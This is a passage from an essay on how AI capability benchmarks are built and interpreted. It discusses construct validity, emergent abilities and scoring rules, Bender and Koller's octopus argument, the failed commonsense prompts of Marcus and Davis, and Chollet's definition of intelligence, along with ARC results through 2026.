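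Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and averaged 62% on the relevant items. The researchers calculate that adding enough copies of the hardest items to the test would lower its average to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

Many benchmarks did badly under this inspection. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also drew considerably on most of the other abilities. Tests of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty. These findings support the skeptics' complaint about construct validity with measurements for each item. They also help explain why researchers disagreed so much over whether models can reason. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the institutions involved, notes that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on a more demanding one. Cambridge Judge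 Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) concludes that both camps were partly right but were talking about different levels of difficulty.

The scales also predict results. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to forecast, from an item's ratings alone, whether a given model would answer it correctly. Given one item that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the program assigned the first a higher chance of success 84% of the time when it had learnt from other items in the same tasks, 81% for new tasks, and 75% for new benchmarks (a coin toss would give 50%). A language model fine-tuned to make the same forecasts from the question text scored 79% on new tasks, which was only slightly worse, but its probabilities were less accurate.

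Microsoft's summary gives an accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, which seems imprecise. The 2025 paper reports 88% and 87% for these two models, but on the pairwise measure just described and for tasks the program already knew. On new tasks, the figures were 85% and 84%.

This result only partly supports the museum argument. Raji and colleagues were right that benchmarks often don't measure the abilities they are named for. But a finite collection of items, once someone had described it systematically, predicted success on other benchmarks to a useful degree. The collection still has gaps, since it contains only text and only about 300 items tested how well a model understands other minds. A single number also doesn't summarize the models' profiles well, because larger models gained mainly in knowledge, while models that reason step by step gained mainly in logic,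 mathematics and, more surprisingly, social understanding.

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, raises an objection that better scales cannot answer. A test-specific trick and a general method can both pass the same test, so inferring the method from the success is a logical fallacy. He is right that success doesn't prove a method, as the network that recognised stars by their position showed. But evidence can still make one explanation likelier than another, and a trick that works on only one test should fail on the next. The harder case, as in the contingent world described earlier, is a system with a separate trick for each of a thousand tests.

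### Benchmarks as rankings

Hardt defends benchmarks as rankings, which avoids much of this dispute because the scores don't need to mean anything by themselves. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to the magazine, he thinks they are fundamentally broken but fixable, and wants to know why they have driven progress anyway.

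Epoch's correlations support him up to a point. Agreement on 77% of pairs is more than enough to tell GPT-4 from GPT-5. It helps much less in choosing between two models released in the same month, since most of the disagreements will be between models of similar ability, which are usually the ones buyers want to compare.

Hardt's remedy is to give every model the same training just before the test. After such training, language models' scores across many benchmarks come very close to varying along a single dimension. If last-minute preparation for particular tests had produced this common factor, equalizing that preparation should have weakened it. Unequal preparation seems instead to have been obscuring it. This counts against the crudest version of the claim about shared targets, but laboratories could still produce a common factor by choosing similar material for the main part of training.

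Raji and colleagues could agree with Hardt on most points. They accepted benchmarks as a tool for choosing between algorithms, but objected when people read the winner's score as a measure of general understanding.

### Sudden jumps and the scoring rule

Researchers also disagree about how scores rise. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which larger language models have but smaller ones lack, and which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring rule often creates the jump in scores.

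Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) and counts as right only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*²⁰:

| Accuracy per token | Accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |

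Accuracy per token improves by only 8 points between the second row and the last, while the published score goes from poor to respectable. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from GPT-3 models by how close they came to the right one, much of the apparent jump became steady improvement. Under the Epoch formula, a steady rise in capability likewise produces scores on any one benchmark that rise slowly, then steeply, then level off.

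Wei replied that for many tasks the strict rule is the right one. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 doesn't help them. In 2024, Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text, rather than by size, and found that performance on some tasks stayed near chance until prediction reached a certain quality, even under smooth scoring rules. The scoring rule therefore explains many of the jumps but probably not all. Even when performance on single tokens improves smoothly, users can't predict when whole answers will become reliable unless someone has worked out how the errors combine.

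The same arithmetic can make a model look worse than it is. Zhou and colleagues use "amalgamation" to describe tests made harder by packing many easy steps into one item. A model that gets 95% of simple additions right will get all ten in a set right only about 60% of the time, although the set requires no more mathematical ability than a single sum. Critics who took a 12% score on exact answers as proof that a model lacked a skill could therefore be wrong, as could enthusiasts who took the later rise to 67% for a breakthrough.

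## Whether a system trained on text can understand it

Most critics of language tests relied on experiments, but Bender and Koller (2020) relied mainly on an argument. In *Climbing towards NLU*, they argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, however high it scores. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, the claim had already set off a long Twitter debate in 2018, and *Climbing towards NLU* won an award at the conference where it appeared. Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had related doubts and published simple prompts that language models got wrong, which other people then tried on newer models.

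### From form to meaning

Bender and Koller's argument has five steps:

1. Form is whatever people can observe of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth.
2. Meaning links form to something outside language. They define it as a set *M* of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that a speaker can use *e* to convey. To understand *e* is to recover *i* from it.
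3. A language model, as they use the term, is any system trained only to predict strings. Its training data contain expressions but no intents.
4. Data that show only one side of the pairs don't contain enough information to learn how the two sides match up.
5. A language model therefore can't learn meaning, and more text won't help.

Bender and Koller support the fourth step, which is the disputed one, with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages by underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

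The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions, it sends "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to send that after similar messages. A is satisfied, but only because she assumes that somebody meant it. When a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help her because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick.

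One objection is that the octopus has seen only two people's messages, while the web contains an enormous amount of text about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller reply that the amount makes no difference, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This overlooks the possibility of learning rules instead. A calculator can use a few rules to add numbers that nobody has added before. A system that learned comparable rules from text could reply sensibly to new messages, whether or not that counts as understanding.

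In Bender and Koller's second thought experiment, a model trains on all the Java programs on GitHub and must then predict a given program's output. They think it couldn't, since it has never seen a program run. Colleagues pointed out that code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify the output a program should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some meaning from these tests, provided its developer had equipped it to interpret them.

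This concession is large because ordinary web text is full of similar material, such as sums with their answers and descriptions of what happened when somebody followed a recipe. If all of this counts as a link to the world, hardly any real language model has been trained on form alone.

### What Bender and Koller expected such systems to get wrong

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions convincingly by following rules in books. Searle argued that the person would still not understand Chinese, so a high score could not have refuted him. Bender and Koller's argument also covered behavior, since they expected a system trained only on form to fail "a sufficiently sensitive test".

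Bender and Koller tried the bear example on GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. In their prompt, a man chased by a bear, with only sticks to hand, asks a survivalist for advice. One of the five continuations included advice to punch the bear and run to the store. Another included advice to put the sticks over his head, with the explanation that this would stop his heart. They also had GPT-2 continue "Three plus five equals". It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. Bender and Koller argued that this sum was beyond "any pure LM", not just GPT-2.

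Evidence against that claim about the limit appeared almost at once. In August 2020, a month after the conference, Marcus and Davis gave GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2, a story in which six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-3 correctly continued with seven. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes GPT-3 doing well on a set of similar questions, including one about counting cookies on plates, which makes it less likely that the frog answer was luck.

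Language models have since solved some open problems in mathematics, as even Marcus accepts. These successes show that the sum was a poor guide to what systems built on language models would be able to do, though they don't bear directly on "any pure LM", because leading models now learn from more than text prediction.

### Marcus's ten limits

Marcus had reached similar doubts by a different route. Deep learning, the method behind almost all recent AI systems, trains neural networks with many layers. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, listed ten problems with it:

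1. It needs enormous amounts of data.
2. What it learns is shallow and transfers poorly to new situations.
3. It has no natural way to represent structure within structure, such as a clause inside a clause.
4. It struggles with inferences that go beyond what a text states.
5. People can't easily see why it gives an answer.
6. It makes little use of existing knowledge, such as the laws of physics.
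7. It can't inherently tell causes from correlations.
8. It assumes that the world stays largely the same.
9. Its answers are good approximations, but people often can't fully trust them.
10. Engineers find it hard to build reliable products with it.

Marcus attached "thus far" to nine of the ten (all but the eighth), so as written they are claims about the systems of the day. He thought many of them came from one weakness, which he had demonstrated in 1997. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers. The networks could copy some even numbers they hadn't seen, but they failed on odd ones, for example turning 15 (1111) into 14 (1110). Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so training had never required the last digit of the output to be 1. Marcus argued that the networks of 2018 still failed in this way on cases unlike their training data.

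On common sense, his criticism went beyond what deep learning had achieved "thus far". He wrote that deep learning had little to offer on questions like whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and that reaching human flexibility would take entirely different tools alongside deep learning. He also doubted that training networks without labels, for instance to predict the next frame of a video, would by itself solve the problems on his list. Language models learn in much the same way, by predicting the next word.

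The prediction about common sense has proved the least accurate. Language models beat the Winograd challenge within two years, and they went on to answer most of the questions Marcus himself chose. His remark that deep learning had no mechanism for learning a concept from a verbal definition is also out of date, since a chatbot can now use a new word once someone defines it. The complaints about data and trust have proved much more accurate. A language model still needs far more text than a child hears, and Marcus and Davis kept finding errors in their later tests.

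### The failed prompts and what newer models did with them

In January 2020 Marcus published a set of easy prompts that GPT-2 had continued badly. When a prompt put two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. When GPT-3 came out that summer, OpenAI did not give Marcus and Davis access to it, so an acquaintance, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their tests. Marcus and Davis (2020) described six failures in *MIT Technology Review*. In one, the prompt described a thirsty person with a bad cold who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead."

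They put the full results online as *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, which covers 157 runs of about 80 prompts, most of them tried at two settings. They judged 71 continuations reasonable, 70 clearly wrong and 16 flawed. They had written the prompts to be hard and had dropped any that a game based on GPT-3 handled well, so they called these totals "essentially meaningless" and asked others not to use the prompts as a benchmark.

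In *My Bet* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander reran nine of the GPT-2 prompts and the six from the magazine on a newer version of GPT-3. Davis and Marcus responded by rerunning their whole set in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022). In 2023 another LessWrong post, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, reported on GPT-4's answers to the fifteen prompts Alexander had used.

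| Prompts | Model | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 that GPT-2 failed | GPT-3, 2022 version | *My Bet* | 5 to 7 right |
| 6 that GPT-3 failed | GPT-3, 2022 version | *My Bet* | 4 right, 1 half right |
| 80, including earlier successes | GPT-3, 2022 version | Davis and Marcus | 40 right, 32 wrong, 8 flawed |
| The same 15 as in the first two rows | GPT-4 | *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* | 15 right |

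Alexander's result on the six magazine prompts is weaker than it looks. Davis and Marcus objected that he had tried only prompts the old model got wrong, so he could detect improvement but not decline. They found some decline themselves when the 2022 version gave the number of frogs as five. Even if GPT-3 hadn't improved at all and each prompt were a coin toss, rerunning six failures would by chance produce four or more right answers about a third of the time (22 chances in 64).

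Their own rerun doesn't show much either. The share of right answers rose from 45% to 50%, which they called a slight improvement. But a difference between samples of this size has a typical error of about 7 points, so the true improvement could have been zero or substantial. They also marked strictly, failing one answer about soup without a spoon only because it suggested asking for a fork if the restaurant had no spoons. They did notice that the newer version gave far fewer bizarre answers.

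GPT-4's result is much harder to explain by luck, since a coin would come up heads fifteen times in a row about once in 33,000 attempts. But the fifteen prompts were only a fraction of those Marcus and Davis had published, and readers of the post soon caught GPT-4 misidentifying the third word of a sentence.

Some of the original failures also resulted more from how Marcus phrased the prompts than from gaps in the models' knowledge. GPT-2 and GPT-3 continued text, and the most likely continuation isn't always the answer to a puzzle. Marcus expected somebody who grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, to speak fluent English. GPT-3 completed the sentence with "Spanish," which Alexander thought reasonable because Americans rarely boast to each other of fluent English. When Alexander asked for the person's likely first language, GPT-3 answered English.

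### Whether the models had seen the prompts

By 2023 the prompts had been on the web for up to three years. That year, Marcus and Davis warned in Communications of the ACM that published examples often end up in training data, and that models often fail again when the examples are slightly reworded. They were responding to a study by Michal Kosinski in which GPT-3 passed classic psychological tests of whether a child can tell that someone else has a false belief. Scientific articles had cited the two papers that introduced the tests more than 11,000 times. In a new version of the test story, Mark moves Anne's bookmark while she is away, and ChatGPT failed to predict that Anne would look for it where she had left it.

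Contamination is a less convincing explanation for the fifteen prompts. One reader of the GPT-4 post pointed out that the web pages quoting the prompts also quoted the bad continuations, so a model that merely copied them would have repeated the errors, such as saying that the juice drinker died. Alexander had checked each prompt against a similar new one and found no sign that OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand. Another reader reworded a couple of the prompts, and GPT-4 did just as well. These checks were small and informal, and because OpenAI keeps its training data secret, outsiders can't rule out that the data included corrected answers, but memorization alone probably doesn't account for all fifteen.

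Marcus also replied, in *What does it mean when an AI fails* (2022), that newer models got more examples right but that he saw no sign they had acquired a model of how the world works. Davis had just told GPT-3 to think step by step and asked it when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again. GPT-3's answer allowed a few hours for the burial and nine months for the birth of a new cow. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find many such failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined the bet in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he also expected them to find many.

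They therefore disagreed about what a failure shows. Marcus thought each one pointed to the same missing ability. Alexander noticed that the examples kept getting fixed within a year or two, though he said this didn't prove Marcus wrong. A reader of the GPT-4 post suggested a sensible test. If some class of problems stays hard for these models, somebody should be able to build a benchmark they keep failing.

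Davis has since tested newer models on harder material. In *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems* (2024), he gave OpenAI's o1-preview 105 original high-school and college problems that he and Scott Aaronson had given GPT-4 a year earlier. He found that o1-preview did significantly better than GPT-4 but still fell well short of perfect, especially on problems that involve spatial reasoning.

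### Why scores can't settle the question of meaning

Bender and Koller considered systems that had learnt to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, without any translated examples. They wrote that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, this would seem to contradict their thesis, but they suggested concluding instead that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. A defender of their thesis could say the same about any other task, including their bear example. And since they never said how sensitive a "sufficiently sensitive" test has to be, a defender can always call a test that a model passes too easy.

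The thesis still has content, but it follows from a definition of meaning, and the most direct reply is to reject that definition. Piantadosi and Hill did so in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They argued that much of a concept's meaning comes from how it relates to a thinker's other concepts, and that language models probably capture important parts of this. "Unicorn" has a meaning although unicorns don't exist, and most people who understand "quark" learnt the word entirely from other words. On this view, researchers would have to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another to determine whether it has meaning, because its training data doesn't settle the question.

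Bender and Koller had already accepted that a model's internal representations capture some aspects of meaning, such as which words are similar, but they called these a weak reflection of actual meaning, insufficient for building a coconut catapult. Both sides think that models learn something about meaning from text, but they disagree about how much and whether it should be called meaning. Models trained mostly on text have since given useful answers to many questions about the physical world, which favors Piantadosi and Hill. This evidence doesn't settle the question, because a defender of Bender and Koller can attribute those answers to the links to the world that later training supplied.

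Marcus still holds that right answers are not enough to show general intelligence. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, 2026) responds to a *Nature* essay in which Chen and colleagues claimed that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad and flexible ability like a person's, already exists. The paper argues that statistical approximation, however good, is not general intelligence, and that very different processes can produce the same behavior. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among pictures they had never seen, but nobody credits pigeons with flexible abstract reasoning for this.

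Their modern example compares how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdict, but by different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment, while models gave confident ratings. A test that checked only the final verdicts would miss this weakness. Some of their other evidence is less persuasive. They cite two analyses from 2023 to show that even the best systems can reliably do only a small part of most jobs, but analyses that old are weak evidence about the systems of 2026.

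In the news example, the models' different process mattered because it made them overconfident, and a better test can measure overconfidence. But if a difference in process never affected what a system did, no benchmark could detect it. Researchers would have to look inside the system, and they would first need to agree on what to look for.

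## Chollet's definition of intelligence and the first ARC test

An ordinary test score can't distinguish two systems that give the same answers by different processes. François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, proposed comparing systems by how much help they need before they can do something new, which does show up in their behavior. He defined intelligence in those terms and published a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to test for it.

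### Buying skill

In 1973 the computer scientist Allen Newell listed the abilities that people use in chess, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Many researchers assumed that a machine would need the same abilities to play well. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but according to Chollet, researchers learned little or nothing about human thought from it. A machine can play chess well without any of the general abilities that let a person learn the game.

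Chollet argued that a developer can "buy" skill at a known task in two ways. One is to build in knowledge about the task, which researchers call priors. If a programmer solves an IQ question and writes the answer into a program, the program will answer correctly even though the programmer did all the thinking.

The other way is to add training data. For example, a program could store game situations, each with a good move, and look up the closest match to each new situation. If its developer could generate unlimited data, the program could play almost any video game well. More data would keep raising its score, but it would be no better at handling situations unlike the stored ones.

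OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, was Chollet's main recent example. OpenAI trained it on 45,000 years' worth of play, and it beat top human players. But within days of its release to the public, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably. It also played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of more than 100 characters.

Testing a system on more tasks doesn't solve this by itself. Developers knew all nine of GLUE's tasks in advance and could train for each one. Chollet wanted tasks that neither the system nor its developer had seen.

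The lookup program proves that high skill can exist without intelligence, but not that any particular system got its skill that way. Chollet accepted that a machine that learns from data may be intelligent. He also thought skill was a good measure for anyone who only wants the task done. He objected to treating a win at Dota 2 as a step towards general AI.

### The definition and the formula

By Chollet's definition, a system's intelligence is how efficiently it acquires skill over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, what it experienced and how much the tasks required it to generalize. In plainer words, he calls it "the rate at which a learner turns its experience and priors into new skills". Schematically, each task contributes

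Expectation[(skill × generalization) / (priors + experience)].

The terms mean the following:

- **Skill** is how well the system performs on the task after training.
- **Generalization** is how far the test goes beyond what the training and the system's built-in knowledge already cover. If the simplest program that did perfectly in training also passes the test, this term is zero.
- **Priors** are the relevant information in the system before training.
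- **Experience** is the relevant information that training adds. Once a system has absorbed something, repeating it adds nothing.
- **Expectation** is an average over the different courses of training that the system might receive. Courses that leave it short of the required skill count as zero.

Chollet then weights each task by how much people value it and averages over all the tasks in the chosen range.

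Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 90 on a task with a generalization value of 0.5. The first needed 20 units of priors and experience, and the second needed 1,000. Their scores are

90 × 0.5 / 20 = 2.25 and 90 × 0.5 / 1,000 = 0.045,

so the first system scores 50 times higher, although an ordinary benchmark would rank them equal. (The numbers are invented.) The gap would be larger if the second system had practised on cases very similar to the test, because the test would then require less generalization from it. At a value of 0.1 instead of 0.5, its score would fall to 0.009, and the first system's would be 250 times higher. Buying skill can therefore lower a system's score twice.

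To define the terms exactly, Chollet used algorithmic complexity, which measures information by the length of computer programs. H(*A*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *A*, and H(*A* | *B*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *A* when it has *B* to work from. Let *S* be the shortest program that performs the task well enough, *T* the shortest one that does perfectly in training, and *I* the system before training. Then

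generalization difficulty = H(*S* | *T*, *I*) / H(*S*)

priors = (H(*S*) − H(*S* | *I*)) / H(*S*).

If *S* is 100 bits long and a 40-bit program could build it from *I*, the priors are 60/100, or 0.6. If *T* and *I* together reduce the necessary program to 10 bits, the generalization difficulty is 10/100, or 0.1. For experience, Chollet adds up the bits that the data at each step of training could save, and again divides by H(*S*).

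### ARC as Chollet first published it

ARC resembles the picture puzzles in IQ tests, but Chollet didn't want to reuse existing IQ tests. Programmers had been writing programs to solve particular kinds of IQ question since the 1960s, which they could do because they had seen the questions. He therefore wrote new puzzles, most of them by hand, and kept some secret. He thought that if one program had generated all the puzzles, a developer could reverse-engineer it and solve them all.

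The first version had 1,000 puzzles, which Chollet calls tasks: 400 for training and 600 for evaluation, of which 200 were private. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), he later renamed the series ARC-AGI to avoid confusion with other benchmarks, and this first version is now called ARC-AGI-1.

Each task demonstrates a rule with about three pairs of colored grids, each with an input and an output. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. The grids use ten colors and can be any size up to 30 by 30 cells. The test-taker gets three tries to build the output grid from scratch, including choosing its height and width. A task counts as solved only if every cell is right, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved.

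One of Chollet's published examples has a red object that moves towards a blue one until they touch. A smaller puzzle of that type, invented here, uses single rows and columns of cells, which are black unless the table gives another color:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | Row of 7: red in cell 1, blue in cell 7 | Red in cell 6, blue in cell 7 |
| Demonstration 2 | Row of 9: red in cell 2, blue in cell 5 | Red in cell 4, blue in cell 5 |
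| Demonstration 3 | Column of 6: red in cell 1, blue in cell 6 | Red in cell 5, blue in cell 6 |
| Test | Row of 10: blue in cell 3, red in cell 9 | ? |

After the first demonstration, the rule could be "move red five cells to the right". The second rules that out, because red moves only two cells. "Slide red to the right until it touches blue" fits both, but in the third demonstration red moves down. "Slide red towards blue until they touch" fits all three, so in the test red slides left and stops in cell 4.

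The rule "put red in the cell just before blue" also fits all three demonstrations, but it would put red in cell 2 of the test row, on the far side of blue. Most people would probably never consider this rule, because they see the red cell as an object that moves and can't pass through another object. The demonstrations alone don't determine the answer, so a test-taker without such assumptions could fail despite reasoning well.

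Chollet tried to list every assumption of this kind that ARC requires. He took them from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about what people know from birth, and grouped them into four sets:

- Objects hold together, persist when something hides them, and affect each other by contact.
- Some things act in order to reach a goal.
- Small quantities can be counted, compared, added and subtracted. (Those in ARC go up to about ten.)
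- Shapes have basic geometric properties, such as symmetry, rotation and being inside or outside something.

ARC uses no words, real-world pictures or learned symbols such as arrows, so a person and a machine with these four sets of priors would start roughly equal.

In 2019 there was little evidence of how well people performed on ARC. Chollet reported that people appeared able to solve most of the tasks on the first try without practice, and that at least one of three people with high IQs had solved each task. This shows the tasks were solvable, but not how well ordinary people would do on them, and Chollet said he hoped to collect more data.

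### What Chollet claimed in 2019

Chollet's first claim was that no existing machine-learning method he knew of, including deep learning, seemed able to make progress on ARC. He thought that deep learning models at the time could handle only new cases close to their training data. But he allowed that methods derived from deep learning might later generalize more strongly, and he did not rule out neural networks ever solving ARC.

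His second claim was about the likely route. He recommended treating ARC as a problem of program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that fits some examples. He sketched a possible solver:

1. Its developers create a small programming language with Core Knowledge built in. For the puzzle above, it might include commands for finding the red object and sliding it until it touches another.
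2. The solver combines these commands into many candidate programs and keeps those that turn every demonstration input into the right output.
3. It ranks the survivors, for instance by how simple they are or how much they resemble earlier solutions.
4. It runs the best three on the test input, one for each permitted try.

Chollet didn't expect the simplest surviving program to be reliably correct. He considered the first step critical to progress towards general AI. But he offered the whole design as hypothetical and didn't rule out others, so a solver that worked differently would count only against his recommendation.

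Chollet's third, much bolder claim was that if a solver reached human level on ARC, people could use a handful of demonstrations to program an AI for a wide range of tasks that normally take human-like intelligence. He argued that people's scores on similar intelligence tests predict how well they do at other mental tasks, and that a solver that shared human priors should be suited to about the same range of tasks as people are.

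The first reason is weak by Chollet's own standards. He had argued that chess skill indicates general ability in a person but not in a machine, and the same could be true of skill at ARC. He seems to have recognized this, since he called his claims "highly speculative" and compared them to Newell's failed hopes for chess. He also warned that a program might use shortcuts to solve many ARC tasks without anything like intelligence, because there were only 1,000 tasks and some probably overlapped in their ideas. He planned public competitions partly to find such shortcuts, and expected any that existed to turn up quickly.

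He also acknowledged that nobody had measured how much generalization each task required or shown that ARC scores predicted anything outside the test. It was uncertain whether Core Knowledge was the right list of human priors and whether the puzzles required only those priors.

### The AI effect

People have often accused AI's critics of redefining intelligence after each success, a pattern known as the AI effect. The writer Pamela McCorduck, whom Chollet quotes, described a chorus of critics who say "that's not thinking" whenever a computer learns to do something new, such as playing good checkers. Another writer, Fred Reed, observed that a machine that beats the world chess champion doesn't get the credit for being very bright that a person would get.

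Chollet answered that the double standard is justified. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and could have used the same ability to learn many other things. A chess program may have been built only to play chess, so its success is evidence of intelligence in the researchers who wrote it. He concluded that "there is no task X such that skill at X demonstrates intelligence", unless X consists of learning a broad range of new tasks.

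This argument convincingly defends people who changed their minds about chess. But a critic could use the same reasoning to dismiss any success, by claiming that it must have come from built-in knowledge or large amounts of training data. To avoid that, a critic has to name a test beforehand and say what passing it would show. Chollet did both with ARC, as Levesque had done with the Winograd challenge.

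The question has come up again because reasoning models have since nearly saturated the first ARC, and Chollet and his colleagues have released harder versions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, says in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the gap it wants to measure, between current AI and human-level general intelligence, is "definitionally a moving target". Its definition is still about learning new skills as efficiently as people do, and the newest test closely resembles one that Chollet suggested in 2019, in which test-takers would interact with a puzzle and be scored by how much feedback they needed. In ARC-AGI-3 they explore unfamiliar games, and the score depends on how many moves they take. These continuities weigh against the suspicion that the foundation has adopted the AI effect as a policy. Even with the new test, Chollet's earlier claim about what a human-level solver of the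 first ARC could do still has to be judged on its own terms.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, considers a different version of the charge, that a definition can be so strict that no near-future system would meet it, however useful. The paper answers that people who favor a looser definition should argue for it openly, since more evidence about what systems can do won't settle which definition to use.

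### Objections to the definition

The main objection is that nobody can calculate the score. Yuri Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, shows that generalization difficulty depends on the programming language in which one measures the programs. Suppose that the two lengths in the ratio are 1 and 100, which gives 0.01. In a language where both programs are a million units longer, the ratio is

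1,000,001 / 1,000,100 ≈ 1.

The same task has gone from requiring almost no generalization to requiring almost the maximum. Even if researchers agreed on one language, no computer program could find the length of the shortest program for every string, or even estimate it to within a fixed error. Gurevich didn't think this ruined Chollet's approach, because he didn't think it really depended on the formal mathematics.

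Rough estimates would also be hard to make. Chollet called it generally impractical to measure prior knowledge in full, and recommended comparing only systems with similar priors. That is feasible for a program whose developers wrote down everything they built into it, but much harder for a language model trained on a large part of the web, especially if its developer keeps the data secret. People are difficult to measure too. An adult who solves an ARC puzzle in half a minute has had decades of practice with objects and pictures, and it isn't clear how much of that should count as experience.

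ARC avoids the problem by leaving priors and experience out of the score, which is the percentage of tasks solved. That percentage measures skill, and it is evidence of intelligence only if the design has kept solvers from gaining the skill through extra priors or experience. The design limits the demonstrations for each task, but it can't limit what a system trained on beforehand. Chollet relied on keeping test tasks private and on choosing tasks for which artificial training data would be hard to generate. The second safeguard seems to have failed, since his foundation now believes that leading models trained on enormous numbers of similar puzzles.

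Other critics doubt that the definition describes intelligence at all. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, points out that children learn better than adults by many measures, so the definition would imply that people become less intelligent as they grow up. Chen also asks how to compare a student who learns quickly up to 90% mastery and then slows down with one who starts slowly but learns faster at the end. Chollet partly answers this by comparing systems only at a fixed level of skill, but the students' ranking may then depend on the level chosen. The objection about children is harder to answer, because an adult's knowledge counts as priors, which lowers the adult's score.

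Chollet would accept Chen's further complaint that the definition takes human intelligence as its standard. He argued that any measure of intelligence needs a chosen range of tasks, and that human tasks are the only range researchers can meaningfully assess at present. He also said he was offering a useful definition for research, not the one true definition, which makes counterexamples from everyday usage less damaging. That still leaves open what real phenomenon Chollet's model describes, a question that Leslie Valiant, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, put to Gurevich. Gurevich thought that learning new skills efficiently is surely a sign of intelligence, though probably not the whole of it.

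A narrower worry is that ARC might measure a talent for one kind of puzzle. The usual reply, which Aguilera Briones finds reasonable, is that the puzzles are varied and easy for people, so a system that fails them must lack something real. This supports reading a low score as a sign of weakness but helps less in interpreting a high one. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a system that solves an ARC task has acquired the rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related cases. The original format can't show this, because most tasks have only one test grid.

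## Results on the three ARC tests and what they show

In 2019 it seemed to Chollet that no existing method could make progress on ARC. By November 2026 leading models had near-perfect scores on ARC and on two harder tests that the ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize) had released since. The table shows the main steps. Most of the 2026 scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list, and o3's score is from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

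| Test | Date | System | Score | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Competition winner | about 20% | Program search |
| | 2024 | Competition winner | 53.5% | Test-time training |
| | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | 75.7% | Reasoning model |
| | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | Reasoning model |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | Competition winner | 24% | Test-time training |
| | Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with added software | 54% | Reasoning model with repeated checking |
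| | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | Reasoning model |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | Reasoning model |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best of four leading models | under 1% | Reasoning model |
| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Reasoning model |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Reasoning model |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness | Reasoning model, with retained memory for the higher score |
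| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 100%, harness not stated | Probably as for Astra's higher score |

The competition entries ran on fully private tasks with tight limits on computing. Companies' models ran on a "semi-private" set, which ARC Prize has to send to their servers. ARC Prize requires the companies not to keep the tasks but admits that some may leak over time.

### How systems solved the first test

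For about three years after the 2020 competition, the best solvers resembled the one Chollet had sketched. The 2020 winner used brute force to search combinations of hand-written grid operations for a program that fitted the demonstrations. But scores hardly rose until 2024.

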